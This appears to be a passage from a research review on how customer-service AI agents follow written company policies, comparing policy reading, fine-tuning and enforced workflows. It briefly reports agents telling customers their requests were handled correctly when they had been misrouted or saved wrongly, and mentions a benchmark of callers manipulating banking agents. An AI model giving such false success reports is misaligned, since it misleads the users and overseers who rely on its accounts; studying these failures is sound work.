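A search tool that returns the ten best matches does so even when none is relevant, and this is hard for the agent to recognise. In Tiwari and Kumar's experiment, queries labelled "Unknown" caused more errors than those in any of the five policy categories. Applying the closest available procedure can be worse than applying none. In the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*, the guideline filter blocked correct actions after the model misidentified the request.

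A search can also fail when the company does have a rule. Even the best searchers in Shi and colleagues' tests missed more than a third of the text they needed. An agent should therefore reword its search and try again, and ask the customer about anything unclear, before concluding that no rule exists.

If the agent still finds nothing, the benchmark's instructions require it to tell the customer that it couldn't find the information, and not to invent policies, tools or actions. It must not ask for receipts or other documents unless the collection explains how to process them. It should offer to transfer the customer to staff only when it is sure it can do nothing else, and should get the customer's agreement before transferring them.

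Suppose someone asks the clothing shop to refund a coat they received as a gift. The shop's procedure covers only people returning their own purchases. An agent that applied it anyway might pay the wrong person, or refuse a refund the shop would have been willing to give. The agent should explain that it can't find a rule for gifts, promise nothing, and offer to pass the request to staff.

Caution matters even more when the customer may be lying. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents with callers who try to get them to do something unsafe. The right response may be to refuse, involve staff or leave a fraud control in place. Such a caller could invent an exception, and the agent should not accept it just because its search found nothing to contradict it.

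## Does an agent trained on worked cases follow a policy as well as one that reads it?

An agent that has learned its company's policy through training doesn't need to look it up, so it can't miss a document. Liu and colleagues tested whether such an agent follows the policy as well as one with the text in its prompt. When the policy stayed the same, the result depended on how well the model could read it, but when the policy changed, the trained agent almost always failed.

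### How the test works

Liu and colleagues wrote a program that generates artificial companies, each with a policy, a database, tools and customer requests. The policies use abstract names such as "Task-Type-1", so common sense is no help. In a sample policy, the first task requires the agent to open one record in each of three database layers and work out five values. One of them is the average of a stored number, 26 and 96. The agent then submits all five in one tool call. A request counts as a success only if every action is correct.

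The program can also nest the policy's conditions to different depths. At depth 1, a rule has a single condition, such as "refund the purchase if it is less than 30 days old". At depth 2, a second condition depends on the first, such as "if the purchase is older, refund it only if the customer has the receipt and the packaging". The clothing shop's full rule has depth 3, because the refund window also depends on the membership level. The main tests used policies with five tasks of five values each.

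The reading agent receives the full policy along with each request. The trained agent receives only the request and a label such as "#P12301". It learned from 1,000 to 30,000 worked cases, each containing a request, the label in place of the policy text, the correct reasoning, and the correct tool calls with their results.

Before training on the worked cases, another version of the agent trained on paraphrases, questions and simulated scenarios that the model itself had derived from the policy. There were fewer than 1,000 questions but 5,000 scenarios for each conditional rule, so a policy with five tasks of five values each could produce 125,000 scenarios.

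### Results while the policy stays the same

The table gives the share of requests that two models, each with 32 billion weights, handled correctly.

| Model | Depth of conditions | Reads the policy | 1,000 cases | 30,000 cases | 30,000 cases and policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 3% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 2% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 1% | 36% | 47% |
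| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 4% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 3% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 0% | 52% | 85% |

Qwen3-32B follows the policy fairly well when it is in the prompt, and training on worked cases never fully made up for removing it. With worked cases alone, the model came within four points of its score with the policy at depth 1 but fell 17 to 20 points short at greater depths. Qwen2.5-32B could hardly use the policy in the prompt, so it lost almost nothing when the policy was removed and improved greatly with training.

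Nested conditions made training harder because they multiply the situations a model has to learn. Three yes-or-no conditions can lead to eight outcomes, compared with two for a single condition, so the same number of cases contains fewer examples of each. With 5,000 cases, Qwen2.5-32B reached 80% at depth 1 but only 14% at depth 3. The simulated scenarios helped most with nested conditions because they covered every conditional rule, whereas cases sampled at random may miss the unusual branches. But a company needs a written policy to generate them.

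Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B gained so little because fine-tuning overwrote reasoning skills it already had. One of their experiments supports this. After training on 30,000 cases, the model scored 46% at depth 3 when the reasoning in those cases was its own, compared with 36% when the researchers had prepared it. Adding policy training raised the 46% to 58%, slightly above the 53% it scored by reading the policy. At least part of the loss therefore came from making the model imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

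Training looks better when a company can also choose which model to use. The best trained agent in the table handled 85% of requests at depth 3, while the best agent that read the policy handled 53%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger commercial model, handled only 6% by reading the policy. However, the models that read the policy date from 2024 and early 2025. Models have since become much better at following a policy in the prompt, which leaves less to gain from training the policy into them.

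Liu and colleagues also tried internalization on τ-bench's retail policy. They rewrote each task so the customer states everything at the start. They then had Qwen3-32B attempt the benchmark's 500 training tasks and used its 282 successes as the worked cases.

| Qwen3-32B on τ-bench retail | Success |
|---|---|
| Reads the policy | 26.96% |
| Trained on worked cases only | 23.48% |
| Trained on worked cases and policy material | 28.70% |

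These percentages correspond to 31, 27 and 33 successes on 115 test tasks. Differences of two to six tasks in a single run could easily be chance, so the result shows only that the three versions performed about equally. Retail is also a weak test of whether a model has learned a policy, because agents can guess many of the rules. Liu and colleagues did not report a result for the airline, whose rules are harder to guess.

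The tests with artificial policies also have limits. Every result comes from a single run, and the agent never has to ask a customer for a missing detail or refuse one who insists.

The worked cases are also much more explicit than real transcripts. A worked case for Ana's jacket would include the facts that she is a silver member, that silver members have six months, and that four months is within the window. The shop's transcript contains none of this. The 30,000-case scores are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a company could expect from the same number of recorded chats.

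### What happens when the policy changes

Liu and colleagues then tested the model with changed rules. In one test, they put an entirely new policy in the prompt. In another, they told the model that parts of the policy it had learned no longer applied, and gave it the new wording. They also asked questions about the original policy, such as how to calculate a certain value, to see whether the model could state the rules as well as apply them.

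The table gives results for Qwen3-32B at depth 3. Where there are two numbers, the first is the score after 1,000 worked cases and the second is the score after 30,000.

| Test | Reads the policy | Worked cases only | Worked cases and policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53% | 1% to 36% | 16% to 47% |
| Entire policy replaced | 53% | 1% to 0% | 7% to 5% |
| Part of the policy changed | 53% | 0% throughout | 9% to 25% |
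| Questions about the policy (out of 100) | 76 | 0 throughout | 59 to 13 |

The model trained on cases alone never scored above 2% after a policy was replaced, regardless of the amount of training. It had the complete new policy in its prompt, just as the reading model did, and before training it could follow such a policy about half the time, so training had made it worse at following a written policy. Its score on a general test of following instructions stayed at about 45%, so it could still follow some instructions.

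Partial changes matter more in practice because companies usually revise one rule at a time. The clothing shop might cut its guest window to 14 days and add a note to the prompt until it can retrain the agent. In this test, such a note never worked for a model trained only on cases. A model given policy training and 30,000 cases handled 47% of requests under the original policy, but 25% when the prompt changed part of it.

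Training on more worked cases made the model better at its tasks but worse at explaining the policy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learns fixed solutions from the cases more than it learns to understand the rules. A manager could not trust such an agent to say how long bronze members have to return a dress, even if it usually processed their returns correctly.

How the policy material is used in training also matters. In the main method, the model first learns to predict all of the material, including the questions, and then trains on the worked cases in a separate stage. Liu and colleagues also tried the same material in ordinary fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict only the answers. After 30,000 cases, the fine-tuned model scored 61 on policy questions, compared with 13 for the main method, but it succeeded on somewhat fewer ordinary requests (42% compared with 47%).

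### Why the old rule wins

After a policy change, the agent has the old rule in its weights and the new one in its context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models on text that contradicted what they had learned in training. Four of them followed the text at least 94% of the time, whether or not the original knowledge was well established. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning must therefore have weakened models' normal tendency to follow the text in their context.

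The likely reason is that the worked cases never included a policy. The model learned to produce an answer directly from a label and a request, and its training never rewarded it for checking the prompt for rules. The generator also reuses names, so "Task-Type-1" can mean one calculation in the old policy and another in the new one. A request under the new policy then looks just like thousands that the model learned to answer under the old one.

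Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found the same gap in a newer method of internalization, which *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes. The method needs no prepared answers. A student model answers without the text, and training moves its answers towards those of a teacher model that can read it. Write x for the request, c for the policy text, p for the student's probabilities and f for the teacher's. Training minimises

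L = E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ f(y | x, c) ) ],

where y is an answer, KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E is the average over requests. The student's answers with the policy in view, p(y | x, c), appear nowhere in the formula, so training can change them in any direction.

Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts for medical questions, content moderation, simple games and mathematics, and then put the original prompt back. In 8 of 14 experiments, this made the model less accurate, even though the prompt contained exactly what the model had been trained on. If the original text can reduce accuracy, a changed text would probably reduce it more.

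The proposed remedy adds a second term to the formula to keep the student's answers similar whether or not it is given the text. With this term, the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was put back fell by about seven percentage points on average. This could backfire for a company that changes its rules, because a model trained to answer the same way with or without the policy text might also respond less to an edited version.

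The opposite approach is to include relevant text in the training examples. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned models on questions accompanied by eight documents and varied how many were relevant. Training with more relevant documents made the models better at using supporting text and worse at answering without it. They also more often followed text that contradicted what they had already learned. The study treats this as a weakness, but an agent that has just received a new refund policy should follow it even when it contradicts what the agent learned in training.

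*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) also links the problem to the training examples, citing a finding by Goyal and colleagues that ordinary instruction training makes models rely less on their context because examples that can be answered without it come to dominate. The paper's own model, trained on examples that required strict use of the supplied text, continued to rely on its context.

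### Training an agent that still reads

*CARE* applies this idea in live service at the food-delivery company Keeta. The agent's input includes the current procedure, both in training and in use. The training data deliberately mixes several versions of the procedures, and each example includes the version in force at the time and the correct answer under that version. If a customer asks for a refund after 20 days, the correct answer is to grant it in an example with a 30-day window and refuse it in one with a 14-day window, so the agent has to read the window to get both right.

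With the procedures in its input, Gemma-4-31B passed 79.0% of 559 simulated cases before training. After training on past conversations in which the procedures were also present, it passed 93.0%. Training and reading the procedures can therefore work together, although the conversations had passed strict checks and most came from a stronger agent, not from staff.

When a procedure changes, the model's weights don't, so the agent has to follow the new text from its input. How well it does so is unknown. Keeta's researchers tested each version of the model only against the latest procedures, and they acknowledge that they argued that mixing versions helps but did not measure it.

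### Outdated text and the agent that reads

An agent that reads its policy will follow the wrong rule if the text is wrong. At a large company, an old version of the policy often remains in a draft, a team chat or another department's guide. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters when policies keep changing.

The paper's largest test uses an imaginary airline with more than 10,000 internal documents and chats, only a few of which contain the rules for customer service. A coding agent reads the documents and chats and builds a customer-service agent. The policies then change five times, with three to nine rules affected each time, and the coding agent has to update the customer-service agent. Every customer-service agent runs on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in the results come from how the coding agent organised the information.

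Some agents searched the original documents. Others used a condensed version, such as a set of linked notes, that the builder compiled and rewrote after every change. Agents that searched the originals did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on entirely new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents that used a condensed version. Both kinds of rule were equally new to the agents, but a search could also find the older version of a changed rule.

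A few outdated versions of a rule did little harm. On one hotel-refund request, agents that held three or four old versions of the rule passed all 14 attempts. Agents that held every rule they needed resolved about seven in ten requests, but only about one in three once six or more outdated versions had accumulated. Devanathan and colleagues ran each combination of builder and design only once, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

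Labels on old documents also help. In a smaller test with a few dozen documents, adding contradictory pages labeled as drafts or archived did not lower accuracy, because the builders read everything and discarded the old pages. Devanathan and colleagues caution that real contradictions are often not labeled.

Old text did the most harm when the current policy had a gap. In one case, the researchers deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The agent should then have left the team field unchanged or passed the request to staff. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these requests. They sent the requests to a team named only in an old note labeled as no longer in effect, and told customers that their requests had gone to the right place. Deleting clauses like this lowered the scores of the builders' agents by a median of 15 percentage points.

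### When the agent remembers the old way

An agent that has the current rules in its context can still follow an old one if the context also includes a record of past work. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a tool, changed the tool without announcing it, and then gave them a similar task. In one example, an agent first scheduled a meeting with the participants listed under "attendees". The field's name then changed to "guests", and the tool description in the agent's context listed the new name. The agent still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the call but saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was arranged.

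In a harder version of the test, the meaning of a number changed and the documentation did not explain the change. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time, agents whose experience was still valid succeeded every time, and agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. When the documentation did contain the answer, inexperienced agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks and agents with outdated experience in 26% to 49%. At most 6% of the experienced agents looked at the documentation before making a change.

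Most of the six models were small and fast, and the changes were to tools, not company policy. But the same thing could happen at the clothing shop if its agent keeps notes on past refunds. A note that a guest got a refund after 20 days was accurate when the agent wrote it, but becomes misleading once the refund window is cut to 14 days.

Telling the agents about the update barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation helped only if it appeared next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Having the agent check the result after each change did work, but it took more than twice as many model calls. Such checks would help less with a refund, because the record would show a successful payment whether or not the guest was still within the refund window. The shop would do better to delete or date its notes whenever a rule changes.

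In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), models often repeated an outdated fact even though the correction was in the same context. They were more likely to use a correction if it named the question it affected. "Guests now have 14 days to request a refund" is therefore safer than "the period in step 4 is reduced to 14 days".

### How much an updated text changes

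*Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) compared agents that still had an old policy with agents that had the updated one, on tasks from τ²-bench. A changed rule was involved in 44 pairs of conversations. In 27 of them, only the agent with the old policy tried something the new policy forbids. In three, only the agent with the new policy did, and in the other 14 there was no difference. Performance on tasks that the change did not affect stayed about the same.

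Editing the text therefore had a large effect, larger than Liu and colleagues could achieve by editing the prompt of a trained model. But agents given the new policy still attempted a forbidden action in 16 of the 44 conversations, and they completed the task in only 10 of the other 28.

Having a language model maintain the policy text can make an agent perform worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two models each rewrote τ²-bench's airline and retail policies 30 times in a row, without feedback on how well the new versions worked. With the final versions, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%.

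The models tended to drop rules that they would not have written unprompted. GPT-5.6-Luna kept 73% of the rules that appeared in every policy it wrote from scratch, but only 45% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the less obvious rules it had dropped brought its pass rate back up to 48.2%, while restoring the other dropped rules did not help. A six-month refund window for silver members, for example, could be lost this way. Someone should compare each new version of the policy with the last before an agent uses it.

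### What one changed rule requires

Suppose again that the clothing shop cuts its refund window for guests from 30 days to 14.

| | Agent that reads the policy | Agent trained on worked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change | Edit the sentence and every other document that repeats it | Correct or remove every case in which the old window decided the outcome, and write new ones |
| Get it to the agent | Release the new text | Train the model again |
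| Test | Try requests from guests and from members whose windows stayed the same | Run the same tests, and recheck every other procedure the model has learned |
| Until the change is ready | Keep the old text, or add a temporary correction | Send refund requests from guests to staff, because a correction in the prompt may not work |
| Undo a mistake | Restore the previous text | Restore the previous model |

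The edit is quick, but keeping a large collection of documents up to date takes care. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests, one change added dozens of new pages and edited old ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for recently modified files and missed the new pages, and the agent it had built then performed much worse. At a later stage, the researchers limited how much text an agent could process at once. Two other builders tested their updates without this limit, and their agents then failed in use. Devanathan and colleagues recommend treating a policy update like a software release, with tests that match live conditions.

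Retraining takes more work at every step. Under Liu and colleagues' method, changing one conditional rule would require 5,000 new scenarios as well as corrected worked cases. Training on just a few new examples to save effort is risky. Keeta's researchers updated their model with 280 corrected decisions. After ordinary fine-tuning, it produced tool calls without stopping. After another common method, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, it handed customers to staff straight away and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. A version of the teacher-and-student method kept the pass rate at 94.1%.

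The update that worked cut confirmed failures from 4.11% to 1.97% of cases, but the share of simulated cases that the model passed also fell by about a percentage point. A company therefore has to recheck procedures it did not intend to change. At Keeta, a new model also has to match the old one on a combined score, do well in a trial with real customers and get a person's approval. Keeta deployed five retrained versions in the ten weeks after its first model went live at the end of July 2026. A company on a similar schedule would wait about two weeks for a change that takes minutes to make in a document, and both methods would also require testing.

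Before retraining, a company also has to find out whether the model or the written policy caused the error. If it trained the model to make up for a mistake in the policy, it would later have to fix both. Keeta's process sends errors in the written procedures to the people who maintain them, and trains the model only on its own mistakes. *PolicyBank* (2026) also separates reasoning errors from gaps in the policy.

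Training an agent on a new rule does not necessarily erase the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which four models gave an outdated answer, such as the previous holder of a position, although they had also learned the current one. Putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. The experiment did not cover procedures, but it is a reason to remove old cases from the training data instead of just adding new ones. The Purdue help desk similarly left out its oldest tickets.

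Newer methods may shorten the time it takes to train a policy into a model. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) encodes a document in a small add-on to the model's weights, with much less delay and memory than earlier methods. The company would still have to test the result, and nobody could check the refund window by reading the add-on.

The main reason for this extra work is to save on processing the policy in every conversation. Internalization shortened the input by up to 97.3% with the artificial policies and by 34.8% on τ-bench. But model providers now charge much less for text that stays the same between calls, because they can reuse their earlier processing of it. One design in Devanathan and colleagues' tests sent large amounts of policy text with every request, but over 90% of its input qualified for the lower rate, so each request cost 16 cents instead of 80.

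## What happens with procedures that are rare or never seen in training?

If a branch of a procedure occurs in a share p of conversations, n transcripts contain np examples of it on average, and the chance that they contain none is (1 − p)^n. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 at the clothing shop is like Carla's, with a customer who is past the refund window but has kept both the receipt and the packaging. Then p is 0.0005, and 5,000 transcripts contain 2.5 examples on average. The chance that they contain none is 0.9995^5,000, or about 8%.

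The collection also has a 21% chance of containing exactly one such chat. If staff make the wrong decision in a fifth of these chats, a model with 100 examples can still learn the usual decision, but a model with only one has a one-in-five chance of learning from a mistake.

Most companies have many rare branches. If the shop has 40 of this kind, 5,000 transcripts will probably lack about three of them, and the chance that all 40 appear is about 3%. The shop would need about 9,200 transcripts to bring the chance of missing a particular branch below 1%.

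A company that doesn't know all its branches can estimate how often a chat will need one that its transcripts leave out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a method, dating back to Alan Turing, that uses the share of examples that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. In the shop's 5,000 transcripts, about eight of the 40 rare branches would appear once, which gives an estimate of 8/5,000, or 0.16%. That matches the true figure, since about three missing branches at 0.05% each also come to about 0.16%. Someone must first sort the transcripts by branch, which is difficult when the chats leave out facts such as the membership level.

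A missing example matters most when the answer can't be inferred from the rest of the data. A model trained on silver members returning coats and shoes can probably handle a silver member returning a hat. But no number of refunds to silver members would show that gold members have no time limit. For arbitrary facts like this, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that a model whose probabilities match its training data will make errors at a rate close to the share of facts that appeared only once in training. The proof is about very large collections. With 5,000 examples, its correction terms are larger than 1, so it guarantees nothing about the clothing shop. An earlier paper on the same theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concludes that it makes sense for a model to consult a database of facts when answering, even if the database contains only facts from the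 training data.

### Why overall accuracy barely changes

If the shop's agent wrongly refuses every customer like Carla, its overall accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 95% to 94.95%. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 61% chance of including no such customer. But if the shop handles a million conversations a year, the agent will turn away about 500 people who were owed a refund.

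A written policy can cover a rare exception in one sentence, and an agent with the whole policy in its prompt receives that sentence in every conversation. If the policy is in a searchable collection, the agent has to find the sentence first. In both cases, the agent still has to apply it. Many rare cases are exceptions nested inside other conditions, and Liu and colleagues found that these are hard even for agents that read the policy.

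### Early systems that could read a new procedure

Dialogue systems had the same problem before large language models. A system trained to book trains could not book flights until its developers had collected and labelled conversations about flights. Mehri and Eskenazi (2021) argued in *Schema-Guided Paradigm for Zero-Shot Dialog* that such models memorize each task's procedure during training and so have no procedure to follow when the task is new. They instead gave the model the procedure as an input, written as a graph, or schema.

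They tested this on *STAR* (2020), a dataset designed for the purpose, which has 24 tasks in 13 domains, such as banking and restaurants. Each node of their graph pairs something the system has said with a possible customer reply or database result, and leads to the system's next action. The model finds the node that most resembles the current conversation and follows it to the next action. In one example, a bank customer had forgotten both their account number and PIN. The model had never trained on banking conversations, but it correctly moved on to a security question and asked for the customer's date of birth.

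To measure performance on new tasks, Mehri and Eskenazi trained a model on all but one task, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every task. The model's F1 (a score out of 100 that balances wrong predictions against missed ones) was 31.2 without a graph and 53.3 with one. It was only 33.8 with an older set of graphs, which covered mainly the system's own actions and left out most of what customers might say. Writing a better graph took 15 to 45 minutes per task.

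In *AnyTOD*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2022) turned the procedure into a program that recommended possible next actions, and the model made the final choice. When they left whole domains of the same dataset out of training, the recommendations raised the F1 of an 11-billion-parameter model from 62.3 to 68.0. A model trained with the recommendations learned to rely on them, even when they were wrong. Its score fell to 39.3 without them and to 35.0 with deliberately wrong ones.

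Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs*, used 12 flowcharts for diagnosing car and laptop problems. Their system found the relevant step or help text, then wrote a reply. They scored the replies with BLEU, which compares a reply's wording with a reference answer.

The table compares the three experiments. Scores are comparable only within a row.

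| Experiment | Known procedure, without guidance | Known procedure, with guidance | New procedure, without guidance | New procedure, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action, schema graph (F1) | 73.8 | 70.4 | 31.2 | 53.3 |
| Next action, program (F1) | 75.4 | 73.3 | 62.3 | 68.0 |
| Written reply, flowchart and help texts (BLEU) | 5.2 | 19.9 | 2.6 | 14.8 |

An explicit procedure greatly helped the models choose the next action when the procedure was new, but it didn't help when they had already trained on conversations that followed it. The troubleshooting system needed its flowchart in both cases.

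Reading a new procedure was still harder than reading a familiar one. Raghu and colleagues' system found the right text for 79% of replies on familiar flowcharts and 59% on new ones. It got every step of a conversation right 32% of the time on familiar flowcharts and 13% on new ones. In validation tests on familiar flowcharts, two-thirds of its errors at flowchart steps came from taking the wrong branch after the right question. On new flowcharts, most errors at these steps came from choosing text from an unrelated part of the chart.

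General models can now do this without training on similar tasks. *CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to convert the flowcharts from *STAR* into code and reached an F1 of 58.5 to 59.2.

These experiments also show that a test of new procedures can easily be too lenient. Zhao and colleagues found that mislabelled conversations had put some of the test domain into Mehri and Eskenazi's training data. Correcting this lowered that model's score on new domains from 55.7 to 51.2. New procedures may also closely resemble those used in training. On the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*, Zhao and colleagues trained their large model on one of ten groups of procedures and tested it on the other nine. It scored 64.3% without guidance and 67% with it. When given the wrong procedure 80% of the time, it still scored 65.9%, so it can hardly have been using the guidance.

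### Training a model to read procedures

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues at the Bangkok company Amity applied this idea to a modern language model. Their agent phones debtors in Thailand. By law, a collector who reaches someone else may ask only where to contact the debtor, and must not mention the debt. When speaking to the debtor, the collector must give their own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. Each creditor adds its own rules, such as how many times the agent may ask for payment, and changes them over time.

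Amity's clients keep these calls on their own computers, where the model has to run on a single 40 GB processor and respond in about a second. The researchers therefore wanted one small model that could read any creditor's procedure without further training.

They write each procedure as a structured file that software can read. A typical file has 15 states, or stages of the call. Each lists the sentences the agent may use, the tools it must call and where to go next after each possible customer response. The file also sets conditions on tool use. For example, the agent must look up the account before stating the balance, but only after the person confirms their name and only once per call.

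Software generates the model's instructions, the tools and their restrictions, the training conversations and the tests from this one file. This prevents the common problem of a company updating the agent's instructions but forgetting to update its tests.

The researchers started with eight base procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls such as appointment reminders and delivery notifications. A program then generated 340 variants by changing features such as tool names, payment-request limits and whether the identity check came first. The researchers withheld one family (a base procedure and all its variants) from training, which left 297 procedures from seven families. If they had withheld only individual variants, the model could have trained on near-copies of the test procedures.

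Another program generated the conversations by following each procedure and choosing customer responses. It favoured responses that had come up less often, so rare branches appeared more often than they would in real calls. The researchers removed conversations that broke any rule the software could check.

They also shuffled and renumbered the approved sentences for every conversation. The model responds by choosing a sentence's number, so if sentence 14 had always stated the amount owed, it could have memorized "14" without reading the list. With the numbers shuffled, it has to read the list each time to find the right sentence.

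The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 2,506 of these conversations. Training took about five hours on one processor.

### Two ways to fail a procedure

The test had 43 scripted calls under four procedures that the model had not seen in training. Three were related to training procedures, and the fourth came from the withheld family. To pass a call, the model had to pass every check.

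Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues divided the main checks into two groups. In a documented check, the procedure determines the right answer, such as which tools the agent must call or which code it must record at the end. In a grounded check, the right answer comes from the conversation, such as the payment date the customer gave, which the agent must enter. At the clothing shop, a documented check would test whether the agent looked up Ana's membership level, and a grounded check would test whether it entered the order ID she provided.

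| Test procedures | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives in training | Documented checks | 53 of 75 (71%) | 75 of 75 (100%) |
| Relatives in training | Grounded checks | 123 of 127 (97%) | 145 of 145 (100%) |
| Relatives in training | Whole calls | 7 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Withheld family | Documented checks | 56 of 84 (67%) | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Withheld family | Grounded checks | 117 of 117 (100%) | 132 of 132 (100%) |
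| Withheld family | Whole calls | 8 of 21 | 18 of 21 |

The untrained model already understood the customers well, so nearly all the improvement was in documented checks. In the family of procedures withheld from training, it used 67 of the 71 required sentences, but it skipped 18 of 63 required tool calls and failed to record the correct closing code in 10 of 21 customer calls. A customer might not have noticed these errors. After training, the model missed three tool calls and three closing codes, all in the three customer calls it still failed.

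Across all four procedures, training raised the number of successful calls from 15 to 40 out of 43. It fixed 25 calls and made none worse. If training had no effect, a result like this would occur less than once in ten million tests.

A larger model passed 37 of the 43 calls without any such training, so giving a larger model the written procedure may be enough for a company that can run one or pay for one online. The model had 27 billion parameters, too many for the clients' processor at the precision the researchers used. The researchers did not test whether training would improve it too.

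"Untrained" here describes a model that was not trained on these procedures, though developers may already have taught it related skills. For example, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training on synthetic agent tasks made a general model better at other agent tasks.

In *FM SO.P*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that training helped the smallest model most. They taught models to tell correct procedures from altered ones, which had a missing step, steps out of order, or a term swapped for a similar one, such as "reimbursement" for "refund". On SOPBench, a seven-domain test separate from Nandi and colleagues' SOP-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 11.3% to 34.3% and a 32-billion-parameter model from 39.7% to 48.3%. But the training material came from the same seven domains, so the study doesn't show how the models would handle a new one.

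### How far the debt-collection result extends

The main weakness of the debt-collection study is that it withheld only one family of procedures. The 21 calls in that family show that the model improved on one new procedure, but not how much results would vary between procedures. The training data also included other debt-collection procedures. Nobody has tested whether the model could follow a refund procedure for a clothing shop.

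The 297 training procedures are also less varied than their number suggests. Only 85 of the 340 variants had a different number of states from their base procedure.

A stronger design withholds each family from training in turn. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) did this across five domains, using a model that judges whether a web agent has followed a policy. The model's accuracy was about 93% on domains it had trained on and averaged 90.8% on the withheld ones. This is encouraging, although judging a finished task is different from carrying one out.

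The simulated customers in the debt-collection test followed paths that the procedure already covered. Real people interrupt, change the subject and give answers that fit none of the listed responses. The test also used text, so the agent never had to handle a misheard name. The perfect grounded scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it would understand real callers.

The scores also don't cover the constraints that software can't check, which make up 27 of the 35 in a typical file, so an agent could break any of those and still pass. Results varied slightly between runs. On one set of 21 calls, the same model with the same instructions passed eight the first time and nine the second.

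Using one file for both training and testing also meant that the test could not reveal errors in the file. If someone at the clothing shop typed "six years" instead of "six months" for silver members, the shop would train its agent to give refunds for six years, and the test would mark those refunds as correct.

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues found 11 defects when they checked their own procedures and the material generated from them. Their scoring had exposed eight of these, including one that led the agent to disclose the balance to a person whose identity it had not verified in about 1% of the generated conversations. The other three had not affected the scores. One was an instruction to record a call as a success when the customer said nothing, which an agent could have followed perfectly. A company that uses this method needs someone to check the written procedures against the law and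 the company's intentions, in addition to testing the agent.

The study also did not test what happens when a procedure changes after training, which is where Liu and colleagues' trained agents failed.

### Does training on many procedures make the difference?

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues did not train comparison models without the shuffled numbers or with fewer procedures, so they can't say which part of their method worked. Other experiments suggest that variety matters.

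*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) fine-tuned models on tasks with one stated rule, then tested them with a different rule in the instructions. In a card game, for example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. On a navigation task with a similar change, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results instead of having it copy examples, raised accuracy to 91.8%.

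*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces the failure to training examples that always state the same rule. A model can do well on such examples without reading the rule. When the training examples varied the card values and stated them each time, fine-tuned models became much better at following new values and remained accurate on the original ones.

The number of different rules may matter more than the number of examples of each. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) found this in a simple experiment where models rewrote strings of text. Once the training data contained enough different instructions, the models could follow new ones, even with few examples per instruction. The debt-collection data was similar, with about eight conversations per procedure.

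The variety in the training examples has to include the kinds of steps the model will need later. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that fine-tuning carries over to new problems when the methods they require were common enough in training. A model could therefore learn to handle refund windows of any length and still have trouble the first time an exception requires two documents.

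Developers can add such cases deliberately. In *AgenticQwen* (2026), a paper on small models trained to use tools, a language model expands each simple workflow with branches for missing information, failed eligibility checks, late requests, conflicting operations and cases that need a person. The clothing shop could generate 50 customers like Carla this way instead of waiting for them to appear in 100,000 real conversations, but only if someone has written down the exception for customers with the receipt and the packaging.

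## Does it help to turn the document into enforced steps?

An agent with the whole procedure in its prompt can still skip steps or do them out of order. To prevent this, a company can have software track the current step and give the agent only that step's instructions and tools.

### A refund, one step at a time

In the design Balaji and colleagues tested, when Ana asks for her refund, the agent's prompt instructs it only to get her name and account ID, and its only tool opens an account. After that call succeeds, the software replaces the instructions and tool with those for validating the purchase. The membership look-up is next, and it returns "silver".

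The decision itself doesn't need a language model. Software can evaluate

refund = (days since purchase ≤ window for this level) or (receipt and packaging).

Ana is four months into her six-month window, so the agent now gets the refund tool. Carla is past her window, so the result depends on the receipt and the packaging. She mentioned both in her message, so a model has to read it and answer yes or no for each. If the model misreads the message, the software will apply the correct rule using false information.

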